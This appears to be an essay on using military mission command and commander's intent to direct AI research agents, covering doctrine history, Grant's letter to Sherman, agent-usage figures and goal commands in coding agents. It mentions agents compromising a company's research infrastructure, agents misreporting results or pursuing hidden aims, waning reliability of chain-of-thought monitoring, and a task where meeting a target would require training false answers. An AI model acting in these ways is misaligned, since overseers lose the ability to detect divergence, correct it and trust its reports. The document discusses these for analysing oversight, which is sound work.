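# Commander's intent and mission command as a model for directing AI research agents

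## Mission command and the case for using it to direct AI researchers

Mission command is a way of running military operations in which a superior tells subordinates the purpose of an operation, the result it should achieve and what they may not do, and lets them choose the method. The armies of the United States, Britain, Germany and several other countries teach it, and NATO includes it in its doctrine. Its opposite is detailed command, in which the superior prescribes subordinates' actions step by step and supervises them closely.

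AI companies now delegate a good deal of their own research to software. AI research agents are AI systems that plan and carry out research tasks over hours or days with little human input. Some writers think people can no longer check every piece of work these agents produce, and propose directing them as a good colonel directs captains, by giving them a purpose and limits. Whether people would still be in charge of research directed this way depends partly on why the method worked among soldiers, and partly on how closely AI agents resemble soldiers in the ways that matter to the method.

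### Command, control and two ways of giving orders

Command, in military usage, is the legal authority an officer has over subordinates by rank or appointment, and the responsibility for using it. Control is the work of gathering reports from a force, comparing them with what should be happening, and changing the orders when they differ. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) quotes ADP 6-0, the US Army's manual on the subject, which defines command and control as a designated commander's use of authority to direct the forces under that commander. The same manual defines mission command as the army's way of doing this, in which subordinates make decisions and choose how to carry them out as far as is "appropriate to the situation".

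A commander who uses mission command therefore still exercises control. The army itself had obscured this since 2012 by using "mission command" for a philosophy of leadership, an area of staff work and the computer systems that supported it. Stenson and Crisco report that the overlap caused confusion. The 2019 edition brought back "command and control" as the general name, which also matched the usage of allied forces, and kept "mission command" for the leadership approach.

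Suppose a brigade has to withdraw over a river by noon, and its commander sends a company to hold off the enemy. Under detailed command, the commander tells the captain to leave at five by the east road, dig in on the low hill, open fire when the first vehicle passes the mill, and report every half hour. If the enemy comes by the west road, the captain radios for new orders and waits. Under mission command, the commander tells the captain that the brigade needs until noon to cross, that no enemy may reach the bridge before then, and that the bridge must stay intact because supply columns will use it the next day. If the enemy comes by the west road, the captain can move to stop them without new orders and knows not to blow up the bridge.

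The same contrast exists in research. A research director, the person or group that gives AI research agents their purpose and limits, can tell an agent to train a model at four learning rates, plot the errors and stop. Or the director can explain that the team must decide by Friday whether to buy a new dataset, and ask the agent to find out whether the data improves results on problems the model has not seen. In that case, the director would also forbid the agent to open the reserved test questions or use more than a set amount of computing time.

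Detailed command suits actions that many units must time together, and cases where a superior sees more than the subordinates do and can reach them quickly. It works poorly when the situation changes faster than orders can travel. Most orders mix detailed command and mission command, for example by fixing the hour of a unit's attack but letting the unit choose its route. The words "appropriate to the situation" in the army's definition allow the commander to give subordinates more or less freedom as circumstances require.

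### The seven principles

The 2012 edition of the manual contained six principles of mission command. The 2019 edition has seven:

- *Competence*, the addition of 2019. Commanders, subordinates and teams need the skill to do the job before anybody can sensibly leave the method to them.
- *Mutual trust*. Superiors count on subordinates to carry out the task, and subordinates count on superiors to support them when a reasonable decision turns out badly.
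- *Shared understanding*. Everyone works from the same picture of the situation, the problem and the purpose.
- *Commander's intent*. The commander states briefly the operation's purpose and its end state, the conditions that should hold when it is over, often adding key tasks.
- *Mission orders*. Commanders write orders that give the result to attain and leave out how to attain it.
- *Disciplined initiative*. Subordinates have a duty to act without orders when events call for it, in ways that serve the intent and stay within the limits.
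- *Risk acceptance*. Commanders decide how much risk the result is worth and accept it, since waiting for certainty also costs something.

Only two of the seven principles, commander's intent and mission orders, concern what the commander writes down. People in a force build competence, trust and shared understanding beforehand, by training and serving together. NATO's keystone doctrine also grounds mission command in trust and mutual understanding, and it counts tolerance for mistakes as part of trust. An organisation that copied only the form of the orders would be adopting the smaller part of the method.

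### Where the doctrine came from

In October 1806 Napoleon routed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt. His corps moved separately and fought together, and the Prussians could not counter them. The officers who rebuilt the army concluded that Prussia could not count on producing a general as gifted as Napoleon. Instead they built up a General Staff of officers with common training, who would make sure that each formation understood its mission and carried it out. Armies were also growing, and commanders miles apart had to coordinate through messages carried on horseback. By the time an order arrived, the situation it described had often changed.

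Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian General Staff from the late 1850s until 1888, expected no plan to survive the first clash with the enemy's main force. He held that an officer who did nothing while waiting for orders did more harm than one who chose the wrong means. But he wanted officers to act within their superior's intent, where he thought their own decisions were most productive.

The historian David Stahel, following research by Stephan Leistenschneider, dates mission command as a doctrine from the reforms that began when Prince William became regent of Prussia in 1858, whereas the usual account runs straight from Jena to Moltke. A cabinet order that December warned superiors against stepping in too early. The German name, *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", reached print only in the 1890s, during a dispute over the doctrine. Opponents wanted standard procedures for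 the attack and feared that wide latitude would break up an infantry assault into separate individual actions. Supporters prevailed after German officers had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, and the army put the idea into its drill regulations of 1906. *Truppenführung*, the German field manual of 1933, ranked passivity as a worse fault than a wrong decision. Historians disagree about how faithfully German officers practised any of this.

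NATO commanders took up the idea in the 1970s, and American doctrine began adopting its language in the 1980s. The US Marine Corps put it into a manual on command in 1996, and the US Army followed in 2003. In 2012, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out three elements of it for all the services: commander's intent, mission-type orders and decentralised execution.

Between the world wars, German officers debated whether units still needed so much independence if radio let a general talk to them at any moment. Distance had been a large part of the case for mission command, and radio made it matter less. Distance is not a problem for a director of AI research agents, because messages reach an agent at once. The director can also read the agent's commands and files afterwards, but is short of time to do so.

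### What AI research agents do now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, describes how the company's research staff use coding agents and gives figures on how much they delegate. A researcher gives an agent a request, such as finding out why a training run keeps failing. The agent reads code and logs, changes the code, runs it, and may start other agents to do parts of the job. In January, staff mostly used agents to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they were also delegating much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. Some teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

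By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June the agents' total running time had been below the human total. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautioned that running time is not evidence of scientific output on the same scale. An agent that spends six hours on a wrong approach, for example, still adds most of a workday to the count. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, came close to treating the ratio as three extra researchers for each employee when he wrote of three days of research output.

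OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Someone has to define those tasks, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company wrote that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn describes as a system that could choose its own research questions.

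A second OpenAI report also titled *Research acceleration*, dated 18 November 2026, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures can't be combined with September's figure on interventions, which was a share of successful tasks only. Success also varied widely by kind of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

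Agent time grew as well. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day in October, eleven times as much as in May. September's ratio was per human workday, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If both counts cover the same people, 5.7 would be about eight per human workday on a five-day week. Two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at once at peak times. More than a tenth had at least sixteen, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

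OpenAI made all of these measurements itself and describes them as preliminary. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded in the tasks behind September's success rates, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. "Researcher" covers anyone in the research organisation, including managers. In November, Infobae reports, the company added that part of the rise in success may come from staff changing which tasks they hand over. The growth in use is better supported than the success rates. Even if those rates are accurate, the agents did not succeed unaided in about two in three of the longer tasks.

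### What it takes to be in charge

Kahn sums up OpenAI's position as a claim that humans remain in charge, citing the company's statement about who sets priorities, judges results and decides on releases. A person can hold all of these decision rights and still have lost control of the work, as a minister can keep the power to sign every order while the ministry does as it likes. A research director is in charge only when three conditions are met at the same time.

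The director sets the purpose. An agent may suggest aims, but the choice among them, and the reasons for it, belong to the director.

The director also learns of divergence while a correction can still prevent most of the harm. Divergence is any action by a subordinate that does not serve the superior's intent or breaks its limits, whatever the cause, including a misreading, poor judgement or a hidden aim of the agent's own. A faulty script for cleaning data can perhaps wait a week for correction, but an agent that has begun probing somebody else's network needs correcting much sooner.

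The director can also make a correction last, so that the agent changes course and neither it nor any agents it has started drift back. This can come from corrigibility, which is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, redirection and shutdown by its legitimate overseers, or from force. On 20 July 2026, after staff at OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, they shut down the service that ran the training environments and restored it with heavy restrictions. In August they moved work on GPT-6 Astra, then the company's newest model, into more secure environments, and in the following week the computing power used by models of that class fell by a further 59.2%. Measures like these do not need an agent's consent, but they are blunt. About 85% of the computing power taken from those models went straight to work on other models. A director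 who wants to redirect one line of research while the rest continues needs a more precise method.

### The argument for directing agents by intent

The case for mission command as a way of staying in charge of AI researchers has six premises.

1. People cannot review every output that AI research agents produce.
2. People can state a purpose and limits well enough to guide choices that nobody foresaw.
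3. The agents read that statement as its authors meant it.
4. The agents hold to it as they work, and they accept correction.
5. People learn of divergence in time.
6. The purpose remains the people's own.

A research director who states intent and leaves the method to the agents stays in charge of them even when they are very capable.

The premise that people cannot review every output supplies the motive for delegating. If people could read everything, they could stay with detailed command, or check all results at the end, and would have less reason to take the risks of delegation. The premise leaves open whether people could check a well-chosen sample or have other AI systems do the reading. Review also takes more than skimming. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision because work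 that appears complete can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to fix. A researcher running sixteen agents has to check sixteen reports for such mistakes.

The next three premises correspond to three ways an intent can be lost before the work is finished. The director may write it badly, so that the statement gives no guidance, or the wrong guidance, when an experiment produces something unexpected. The agent may misread a good statement by taking its wording too literally. Or the agent may understand the statement and do something else. The useless result looks much the same to the director in all three cases, but the remedies have little in common. Rewriting helps with a bad statement. A backbrief, in which the subordinate explains to the superior before acting how it understood the mission and means to carry it out, can reveal a misreading. Neither does much about an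 agent that understood the intent, gave a correct backbrief and then did something else, so holding to the intent needs its own premise. That premise has two parts, because an agent could be faithful to the original statement and for that reason resist a director who later changes it.

If people reviewed everything, they would almost automatically learn of divergence in time. When they do not, they need another way to detect it. AI companies have relied on reading an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers this method less and less reliable. The premise requires only that some method, not necessarily this one, reveals divergence soon enough.

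The last premise concerns the director more than the agents. Even if the agents understand the intent, keep to it, and report honestly, the director could end up approving purposes that the agents had in effect chosen, because they picked the options, ran the tests and wrote the summary behind the decision. This problem seldom arose in this form among the people who developed mission command, because the superior normally knew more than the subordinate about the larger purpose. At OpenAI, people still supply most of that larger view. Infobae reports that researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named as central to the company's recent models. Researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, did the same for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex,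 OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

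## What an intent statement says, and how it differs from an order or a target

An intent statement is usually a few sentences that a subordinate can repeat from memory. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) describes it as "a unifying idea that allows decentralized execution within an overarching framework". The commander has to write it so that a captain whose orders no longer fit the situation can use it to decide what to do.

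### The parts of an intent

In the US Army's version, an intent has three parts. The *purpose* is the larger reason for the operation. A unit's mission statement already gives the reason for its own task, so the purpose describes what the operation makes possible for the higher-level force. *Key tasks* are what the whole force must do to succeed, whichever plan it follows, rather than assignments to particular units. The *end state* covers the commander's own force, the enemy, the ground and the civilian population. The joint definition, which covers all the US services, requires only a purpose and an end state.

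Australian orders have a purpose, a *method* and an end state. The method briefly describes how the commander expects to get from the present situation to the end state. According to Grounded Curiosity's *Australian Tactical Design*, commanders once expressed their intent mostly through a "method statement", a paragraph of ordinary prose about the effects they meant to have on the enemy.

At the river crossing in the last section, the brigade commander's purpose in either army might be to get the brigade across in fighting condition so that it can defend the far bank. The end state might be the whole brigade across by noon, the enemy still short of the river, and the bridge standing. An American commander might add the key task of keeping the enemy off both roads to the bridge. An Australian might add a method, such as delaying the enemy on two ridges in turn with a reserve near the bridge.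 If the enemy takes the nearer ridge at dawn, the key task still applies in full, but part of the method has failed and the captain has to work out how much of the rest still applies. The method does, however, give the captain a better idea of what the neighbouring companies will be doing.

### Why the definition keeps changing

American doctrine has asked commanders to express their intentions since 1905. But in *Commander's Intent*, a 1995 monograph from the army's School of Advanced Military Studies, Patterson found no standard definition of intent that the whole army accepted, even though evaluators were already using intent statements to praise success and assign blame.

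Commanders have long disagreed about who should know the intent. German commanders of the late nineteenth century told only the headquarters that needed to know, partly for secrecy and partly because they feared that too much knowledge would distract subordinates when the plan changed. Eben Swift, who brought the idea into American teaching, put intentions in a *letter of instruction*, a free-form document in which a senior commander explained the object of operations. The field order that went to the troops gave them tasks to carry out with little modification, and no explanation. In 1906 Swift wrote that only the commander's staff needed to know about future intentions. Modern doctrine shares intent more widely. ADP 6-0 calls for the intent to reach the lowest possible level, and for subordinates to understand the intent of the commander two levels above them.

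Confusion over terms also caused trouble. Ryan's *Initiative and Intent*, a 1997 monograph from the same school, separates *intent*, the broad aim of an operation, from *intentions*, the plan for achieving it. Doctrine writers had used the two words interchangeably since 1905. An officer who is thinking of intentions will naturally fill the statement with plans, so that it overlaps with the *concept of operations*, the part of an order that describes how the units will fight together. Dotterer's *Commander's Intent* reported this problem at the US Army's training centre in Germany, where company commanders issued lengthy guidance under the heading of intent, the line between intent and concept blurred, and missions suffered.

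Armies have repeatedly changed what an intent statement includes. For much of the 1990s, American officers wrote purpose, method and end state, as Australians do. The US Army's 1997 staff manual replaced the method with key tasks, on the grounds that the concept of operations already covers the method. The other services had their own versions. A definition published by the Marine Corps Association made the end state compulsory and the purpose optional, while the association's *Commander's Intent* treats the purpose as the enduring part, which guides action while the tasks change. In Britain, a critic on Wavell Room (2021), a site for military writers, complained that the army's format included an "outcome" and an "end-state" that sounded remarkably similar, and proposed opening with what the commander wants in plain English. Manuals are also replaced for routine administrative reasons. The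 Australian Army's *The Military Appreciation Process* (2023) replaced a 2009 edition, and a new joint publication superseded it in October 2024, according to The Cove, the army's professional education site.

Ryan thought officers should have asked what a subordinate needs to know to act well without orders, instead of debating what information an intent should supply. The psychologist Gary Klein came closer to that approach in the 1990s, when he studied 35 intent statements and sorted the kinds of information that commanders communicate. All but one described the desired outcome. His list also includes the reasoning behind the plan, decisions the subordinate may face, and *antigoals*, which are outcomes the commander wants to avoid. A research director has no inherited format and can start from Ryan's question.

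### How superiors attach limits

A captain given only a purpose and an end state could justify almost any action that seemed to help. Commanders therefore add several kinds of limits, mostly in parts of the order other than the intent statement.

- **Boundaries.** A commander draws lines on the map around each unit's area. The unit moves and fires freely inside its own area and needs its neighbour's agreement to fire or move across the line. For an AI research agent, the equivalents are the files, machines and datasets it may use.
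- **Tasks that must be done.** American joint doctrine calls such a requirement a constraint. The brigade commander might require the captain to report when the last vehicle is over. This limits the captain, who may not skip the report even on seeing a better use for the radio operator.
- **Acts that the superior forbids.** Joint doctrine calls these restraints. The ban on blowing up the bridge is one.
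- **Decisions that the superior keeps.** ADP 6-0 requires commanders to identify the decisions that are theirs alone and that they cannot delegate. The brigade commander might keep the decision to destroy the bridge if the enemy is about to take it.

The ban on blowing up the bridge and the reserved decision to destroy it produce the same behaviour from the captain until the enemy arrives. At that point, the captain under the ban has no other option, while the captain under the reserved decision can call the brigade commander, who can weigh the loss of the bridge against things the captain can't see. This only helps if the commander answers in time.

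Resources are limits as well. ADP 6-0 recommends managing risk by controlling how many tasks a subordinate gets and what information, forces, material and time come with them. It also says that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, and remains accountable for what subordinates do with that authority. Because commanders answer for badly drawn limits, they have a reason to draw them carefully, but they may also be tempted to draw too many. Forty prohibitions and a dozen compulsory reports would turn mission command back into detailed command, even if the order still called it mission command. Events can also make a limit absurd, and armies have separate rules for departing from an order in those cases.

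### Grant's letter to Sherman

Ulysses S. Grant became commander of all the Union armies in March 1864, during the American Civil War. On 4 April he wrote to William Tecumseh Sherman, who commanded in the west. The letter predates any American doctrine on intent and follows no set format.

Grant opened with the design of the whole campaign, "to work all parts of the army together, and somewhat towards a common centre". He then described what each of the other forces would do. Nathaniel Banks was to finish his expedition in Louisiana and move against Mobile. Benjamin Butler would operate against Richmond from the south side of the James River. Grant would stay with the Army of the Potomac and go after Robert E. Lee's army wherever it was, while Franz Sigel's columns advanced from West Virginia. All of this explained to Sherman what his own campaign was part of, so it served as a statement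 of purpose rather than an instruction.

Sherman's job takes up one sentence. He was to move against Joseph Johnston's Confederate army "to break it up", and to get as far as he could into the interior of the enemy's country, doing all the damage he could to its "war resources". In today's terms, these are two key tasks.

Grant then left the method to Sherman. He would "simply lay down the work it is desirable to have done" and leave Sherman "free to execute it in your own way", without proposing a plan of campaign himself. In the next sentence he asked Sherman to submit a plan of operations as early as he could, so Grant would still see the plan before the troops marched.

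The limits are few and mostly about time. No army except Banks's was to leave its assembly point until Grant gave the word, and he wanted to be ready by 25 April if possible. Grant reserved the decision on when to start because his plan depended on the armies moving together, so that the Confederates couldn't shift troops from one front to another.

Grant ended with Sigel, from whom he did not expect great results. Either Sigel would get through and do damage, or the enemy would have to send a large force to stop him. If Sigel couldn't do the skinning, Grant wrote, he could "hold a leg while some one else skins". An officer who knew only his task would regard being stopped in the mountains as failure, but one who knew the purpose would see that it was worth staying there to keep the enemy busy.

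The letter's weak point is its end state, because "as far as you can" sets no stopping point. Grant also did not rank the two key tasks.

Sherman replied on 10 April with an outline of how his three armies would advance and what he would do if Johnston fell back across the Chattahoochee, the river in front of Atlanta. He also promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Banks. Grant had not included this in the sentence about Sherman's job, but it follows from the description of the whole campaign. The reply served as a backbrief and would have shown Grant that Sherman understood more than his own part.

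Sherman took Atlanta on 2 September, but the Confederate army, now under John Bell Hood, escaped. In October Hood marched north to attack the railway that supplied Sherman. The two key tasks now lay in opposite directions, as the enemy's army was heading for Tennessee, away from the open interior of Georgia. Sherman telegraphed Grant on 9 October that he couldn't protect the railway and would lose a thousand men a month trying, without result. He proposed to wreck the line and march his army to Savannah, on the Atlantic coast, living off the country.

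Grant had doubts because he suspected Hood meant to invade Tennessee. On 11 October he agreed to the march if Sherman was satisfied it could be made while "holding the line of the Tennessee River firmly". At the start of November he asked whether it wouldn't be better to ruin Hood first. Sherman argued that Hood would retreat and draw him away from Georgia, and that George Thomas, whom he had left in Tennessee with reinforcements, could deal with Hood. On 2 November Grant told him to go on as he proposed. Sherman left Atlanta in the middle of the month with about 60,000 men, was out of touch for several weeks, and occupied Savannah on 21 December. Thomas had broken Hood's army at Nashville a few days before.

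Sherman chose the method himself, and people often cite the march as an example of a subordinate's freedom. But he asked Grant to approve it, because it meant handing half of his original job to somebody else. Grant objected twice, heard Sherman's reasons, and consented with a condition. The purpose in the April letter stayed the same throughout and gave the two men a shared basis for their arguments.

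### Tasks, plans, targets, specifications and values

Several other things can take the place of an intent in an order, and they look much alike as long as events go as expected. Their differences become clear when the subordinate's task becomes impossible or is finished early. The table shows both cases for the captain at the river. In the first, the enemy already holds the low hill when the company arrives. In the second, the brigade gets across by ten, two hours early.

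| What the captain has | The enemy already holds the hill | The brigade is across by ten |
|---|---|---|
| A task: hold the low hill until noon | No guidance | Stay on the hill until noon |
| A plan: the hill until eleven, then the mill, then the bridge | Guidance only if the planner foresaw this | Keep to the timetable |
| A target: delay the enemy by six hours | Delay them anywhere, for as long as possible | Keep fighting until the six hours are up |
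| A full specification: instructions for every listed case | The right action if the case is on the list | The same |
| Good values | Don't waste lives, and protect civilians | The same |
| An intent: get the brigade over, keep the enemy off the bridge, save it for tomorrow's supply columns | Block the roads from somewhere else | Stop holding the hill and guard the bridge |

A target is the easiest of these to mistake for an intent, because it leaves the method open. The captain with a task gets stuck, while the captain with a target keeps going and may lose soldiers for a delay that nobody needs any more. That captain doesn't know why the commander chose the number.

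A full specification is better than an intent statement when someone can write one. In software, people can sometimes specify the correct output for every input, as with a sorting routine or a file format. In war nobody can, because events make the plan obsolete. Research has the same difficulty in a stronger form, because a director who could list every result an experiment might produce, and the right response to each, would have little need to run it.

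Unlike an intent, good values come from the subordinate's upbringing and training and apply to every job. A decent captain with no orders would still refuse to shoot prisoners, but he couldn't know from decency alone that a brigade needs until noon. Similarly, an AI agent with excellent values and no intent might do admirable work on a question that its director doesn't care about. Conversely, an intent doesn't protect against a bad purpose. ADP 6-0 therefore requires subordinates' decisions to be both ethically based and within the commander's intent.

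An intent also stops being useful at some point. If enemy aircraft destroy the bridge at eight, the brigade can't cross, and a statement about getting it across no longer helps a captain decide what to do. This is why it helps to know the intent two levels up. A captain who knows that the division wanted the brigade over the river to protect a town can at least start thinking about how else to protect the town.

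### One research question in three forms

Suppose an AI company trains its models partly by *preference training*, in which people compare pairs of answers and the training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. After this training, a model's score on a set of 2,000 factual questions drops from 78% to 70%. The research director wants to know why the method makes the model less truthful, and gives the job to an AI research agent. On the first day, the agent discovers that for 300 of the questions, the answer key repeats a popular misconception and marks the true answer wrong.

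Written as a step-by-step order, the job might look like this:

1. Load the model as it was before preference training and as it was afterwards.
2. Put the 2,000 questions to both versions and mark the answers with the key.
3. Do the same for five copies saved during the training.
4. Plot the score against training time.
5. List the twenty questions on which the answers changed most.

The order has no step for a faulty key, so an obedient agent returns a tidy plot of the wrong quantity. A more careful agent reports the fault and waits, which is fine if the director reads the message that day. The order's one advantage is that once somebody has corrected the key, anyone can repeat the same steps and compare the two plots.

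As a target, the job might be to raise the trained model's score on the question set to 90% without making it less helpful. The fault does more damage here because the agent can carry on as if nothing had happened. A score of 90% means matching the key on 1,800 questions, but the key is correct for only 1,700, so the agent can reach the target only by getting the model to give at least 100 false answers. The target also changes the job from explaining the drop to removing it. Even if the agent succeeded, the director still wouldn't know why the method had caused the drop.

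Written as an intent with limits, it might read:

> **Purpose.** The team must decide by 30 June whether to use preference training on the next model. It will give up the method only if the loss of truthfulness is real and unavoidable. **Key tasks.** Establish whether the trained model really makes more false statements. If it does, find out whether it has lost the right answers or still has them but gives answers people prefer. **End state.** The team has an explanation that survived an experiment that could have refuted it, or a plain account of what remains unknown. Another group can repeat the work. **Limits.** Use at most 2,000 hours of computing time. Do not open the reserved test questions. Report any fault in the data the day you find it. Ask before retraining a model that other teams use. The team decides whether to keep the method.

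With this version the agent has a reason to treat the faulty answer key as a finding. The drop from 78% to 70% is 160 questions, and the key is wrong on 300. The whole drop could come from those 300 if preference training had taught the model to stop repeating misconceptions. In that case the trained model would be more truthful, and the team would be about to abandon a good method. The agent should report the fault at once, then correct the 300 answers or find other questions and measure again.

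At the same moment, the agent has a reason to break the limits. The reserved test questions are clean, available and exactly the right kind, so using them would seem to the agent to serve the purpose. But the team is reserving them to test later models fairly, and they would no longer be a fair test if an agent used them even once and then adjusted its experiments. The agent may ask for permission to use them but may not use them without it.

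An agent given only the order stops if it has a convincing explanation after two days. An agent that also knows the intent can use the remaining time to test a remedy on a small model of its own, because the team's decision depends on whether the loss is avoidable. It must ask before retraining a shared model.

The intent makes more work for the director, who has to assess an argument, whereas the order would have produced a plot. The agent also picks the replacement questions, and may pick badly. The statement doesn't explain "truthful" fully enough to settle whether a model that declines to answer is being truthful. Agents may misread such a statement, and only experiments can show how often. A director could also combine the forms, for example by making the fixed before-and-after comparison a required task within the intent.

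### Goal commands in coding agents

Two of the most widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, gained something like this in 2026 with a command called /goal. Normally a coding agent works through a request, reports back and waits. After the user sets a goal, the agent keeps starting new turns until the goal's condition is met.

According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, a page of the Codex documentation, the text of a goal is both the agent's starting prompt and the test of whether the work is finished. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* calls a goal a "completion contract" and recommends that it cover six things: the outcome, the evidence that will prove it, what must not get worse, which files and tools the agent may use, how to choose the next attempt, and when to stop and report that no defensible path remains. One example goal is to bring the response time of a shop's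 checkout page below 120 milliseconds while all the correctness tests still pass. The model can start a goal and can mark one complete when the evidence supports it, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear one. Running out of budget does not count as finishing.

Claude Code uses a second model to judge whether the goal has been met. According to Anthropic, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation after each turn and returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible. "Not yet met" comes with a reason, which the agent uses as guidance for its next turn. "Impossible" clears the goal and records a failure. The second model cannot run commands or open files, so it judges only what the agent has put into the conversation. Anthropic advises users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as a test result, and to specify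 the check that should prove the condition and anything that must not change while the agent works. A separate judge guards against an agent that assesses its own work too leniently, but it is much weaker protection against one that misreports a result.

Both commands take limits and a completion condition, which corresponds to the end state in an intent statement, but neither has a place for a purpose. Users can include a reason in the free text, but the check at the end of each turn is still whether the condition holds. If the agent finishes the goal early, it stops. If the goal proves impossible, the agent may try other routes to the same outcome, and then it should report what is blocking it. It has no basis for choosing a different outcome that would serve the user just as well. Users probably want this behaviour for many programming jobs.

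OpenAI's own research example gets closer to an intent. The user wants to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper on training neural networks to manage trading risk. OpenAI calls the bare instruction to reproduce the paper underspecified. Its better goal is to produce the strongest reproduction that the available materials allow, attempt every headline result, and end with a report that separates what Codex reproduced from what it approximated and what remained blocked. The paper's published materials lack the original random seeds, the simulated market data and the saved networks, so Codex rebuilt the pricing calculations, trained substitute networks and labelled the result as approximate. Codex could work around the missing data because the goal defined partial success in advance. But the goal doesn't explain why the user wants the reproduction. Someone deciding whether to trade with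 the method would want Codex to focus on different claims than someone checking the mathematics. This is also a single example that OpenAI chose, and it includes no comparison run under the weaker goal.

One example in OpenAI's *Follow a goal* closely resembles the truthfulness score. The agent edits a set of prompts until they reach a target score on a suite of tests, examining the failures after each change. It must stop when the score is met or when further edits "would need product or policy guidance", and the second condition is in effect a reserved decision. The goal includes no instruction for handling a faulty test, although an agent that examines the failures has a fair chance of noticing one. The same page suggests thinking of a goal as a background task that the user doesn't need to monitor. That is convenient for migrating code but hard to reconcile with the requirement that a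 director learn of divergence in time.

### The developers' advice on outcomes and steps

The companies' general advice on instructing their models has moved in the same direction as the goal commands. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing "the destination rather than every step". Older models needed detailed instructions about the process, but with newer ones the extra detail can narrow the search for a solution or make the answers mechanical. The guide reserves words like "always" and "never" for rules that must hold in every case, such as safety rules, and suggests decision rules for matters of judgement. Other OpenAI documentation makes an exception for cases where the exact path matters. OpenAI's guide for ordinary ChatGPT users, as The Decoder reports, divides a prompt into four optional parts: a goal, context, an output format and boundaries.

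In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the company deleted over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. For example, it replaced a rule against writing code comments by default with an instruction to write code that reads like the code around it. This is decent evidence that the newest models don't need the old rules for programming, although Anthropic made the measurement itself and coding evaluations usually have clear right answers. It leaves open how well the same models would work from a stated purpose in research, where they often have to work out what a good answer would be.

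The advice is also mixed. The Codex documentation also recommends breaking complex work into smaller, focused steps, which are easier for the agent to test and for the user to review. This is the traditional argument for detailed command, and it still holds when someone intends to review the work.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises giving the model the reason for a request as well as the request itself. It reports that the model tends to perform better when it knows what the larger task is, who the task is for and what the result will enable them to do. A user could put those three facts in front of a /goal condition and have most of an intent statement. The guide also reports that the model occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email, and recommends stating explicitly what the model should and should not do.

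Both companies also suggest which decisions the agent should bring back to the user. Anthropic lists destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, and input that only the user can provide. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* has a similar list, and encourages the model to proceed on reasonable, reversible assumptions as long as it states them. In both cases the agent judges, during the work, whether a change of scope is real and whether an assumption is reversible.

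## When a subordinate may depart from an order

An officer who knows the purpose of an order can tell when following it no longer serves that purpose. Armies that teach mission command want officers to act on this knowledge. But they have also seen officers use it as an excuse to do as they pleased, so their doctrine sets conditions for departing from an order.

### The conditions in the manuals

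*Truppenführung*, the German manual of 1933, requires a leader to make a new decision when the mission no longer gives enough basis for action or when events have overtaken it. Anyone who changes a mission or fails to carry it out must report this and take sole responsibility for the results. In every case, the leader must act "within the framework of the whole". *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) translates the passage and compares it with the 1921 manual.

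Sonnenberger, a German lieutenant colonel, also describes current German military doctrine, which adds a condition to those in the 1933 passage. Subordinates may depart from an order only if they must act quickly and cannot get the superior's decision or wait for it.

The U.S. Army's ADP 6-0 requires subordinates to use their initiative when existing orders "no longer make sense", even in a tightly controlled operation. In doing so, they must stay within the limits set by the commander's intent.

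No single manual lists all the conditions, but together they come to five:

1. The order no longer fits the situation.
2. The subordinate cannot ask the superior in time.
3. The act serves the superior's intent and stays within the limits.
4. The subordinate reports it at once.
5. The subordinate answers for the result.

German instructors gave officers less freedom to change a mission than the manual did. Military Intelligence Service's *German Tactical Doctrine* (1942), available on Lone Sentry's *WW2 German Tactical Doctrine* page, is an American summary of what the German staff college taught, based on relevant parts of *Truppenführung*. It allows an officer to change a mission only when unavoidable circumstances have made it impossible. He must then choose a substitute that helps the general plan and notify the next higher commander at once. Suppose the captain at the river could hold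 the low hill as ordered, but sees a chance to capture the enemy's headquarters. The staff college's rule requires him to stay on the hill, while the manual's wording would at least let him argue that events had overtaken his mission.

### What each condition is for

A subordinate who departs from an order because it no longer fits must be acting on new information, not just a difference of opinion. Sonnenberger's test is whether the commander would have given the same mission had he known how the situation would develop. A captain ordered to occupy a low hill can go elsewhere if he finds the enemy already there. He can't do so because he always thought the hill a poor position, since the brigade commander knew about the hill when he gave the order.

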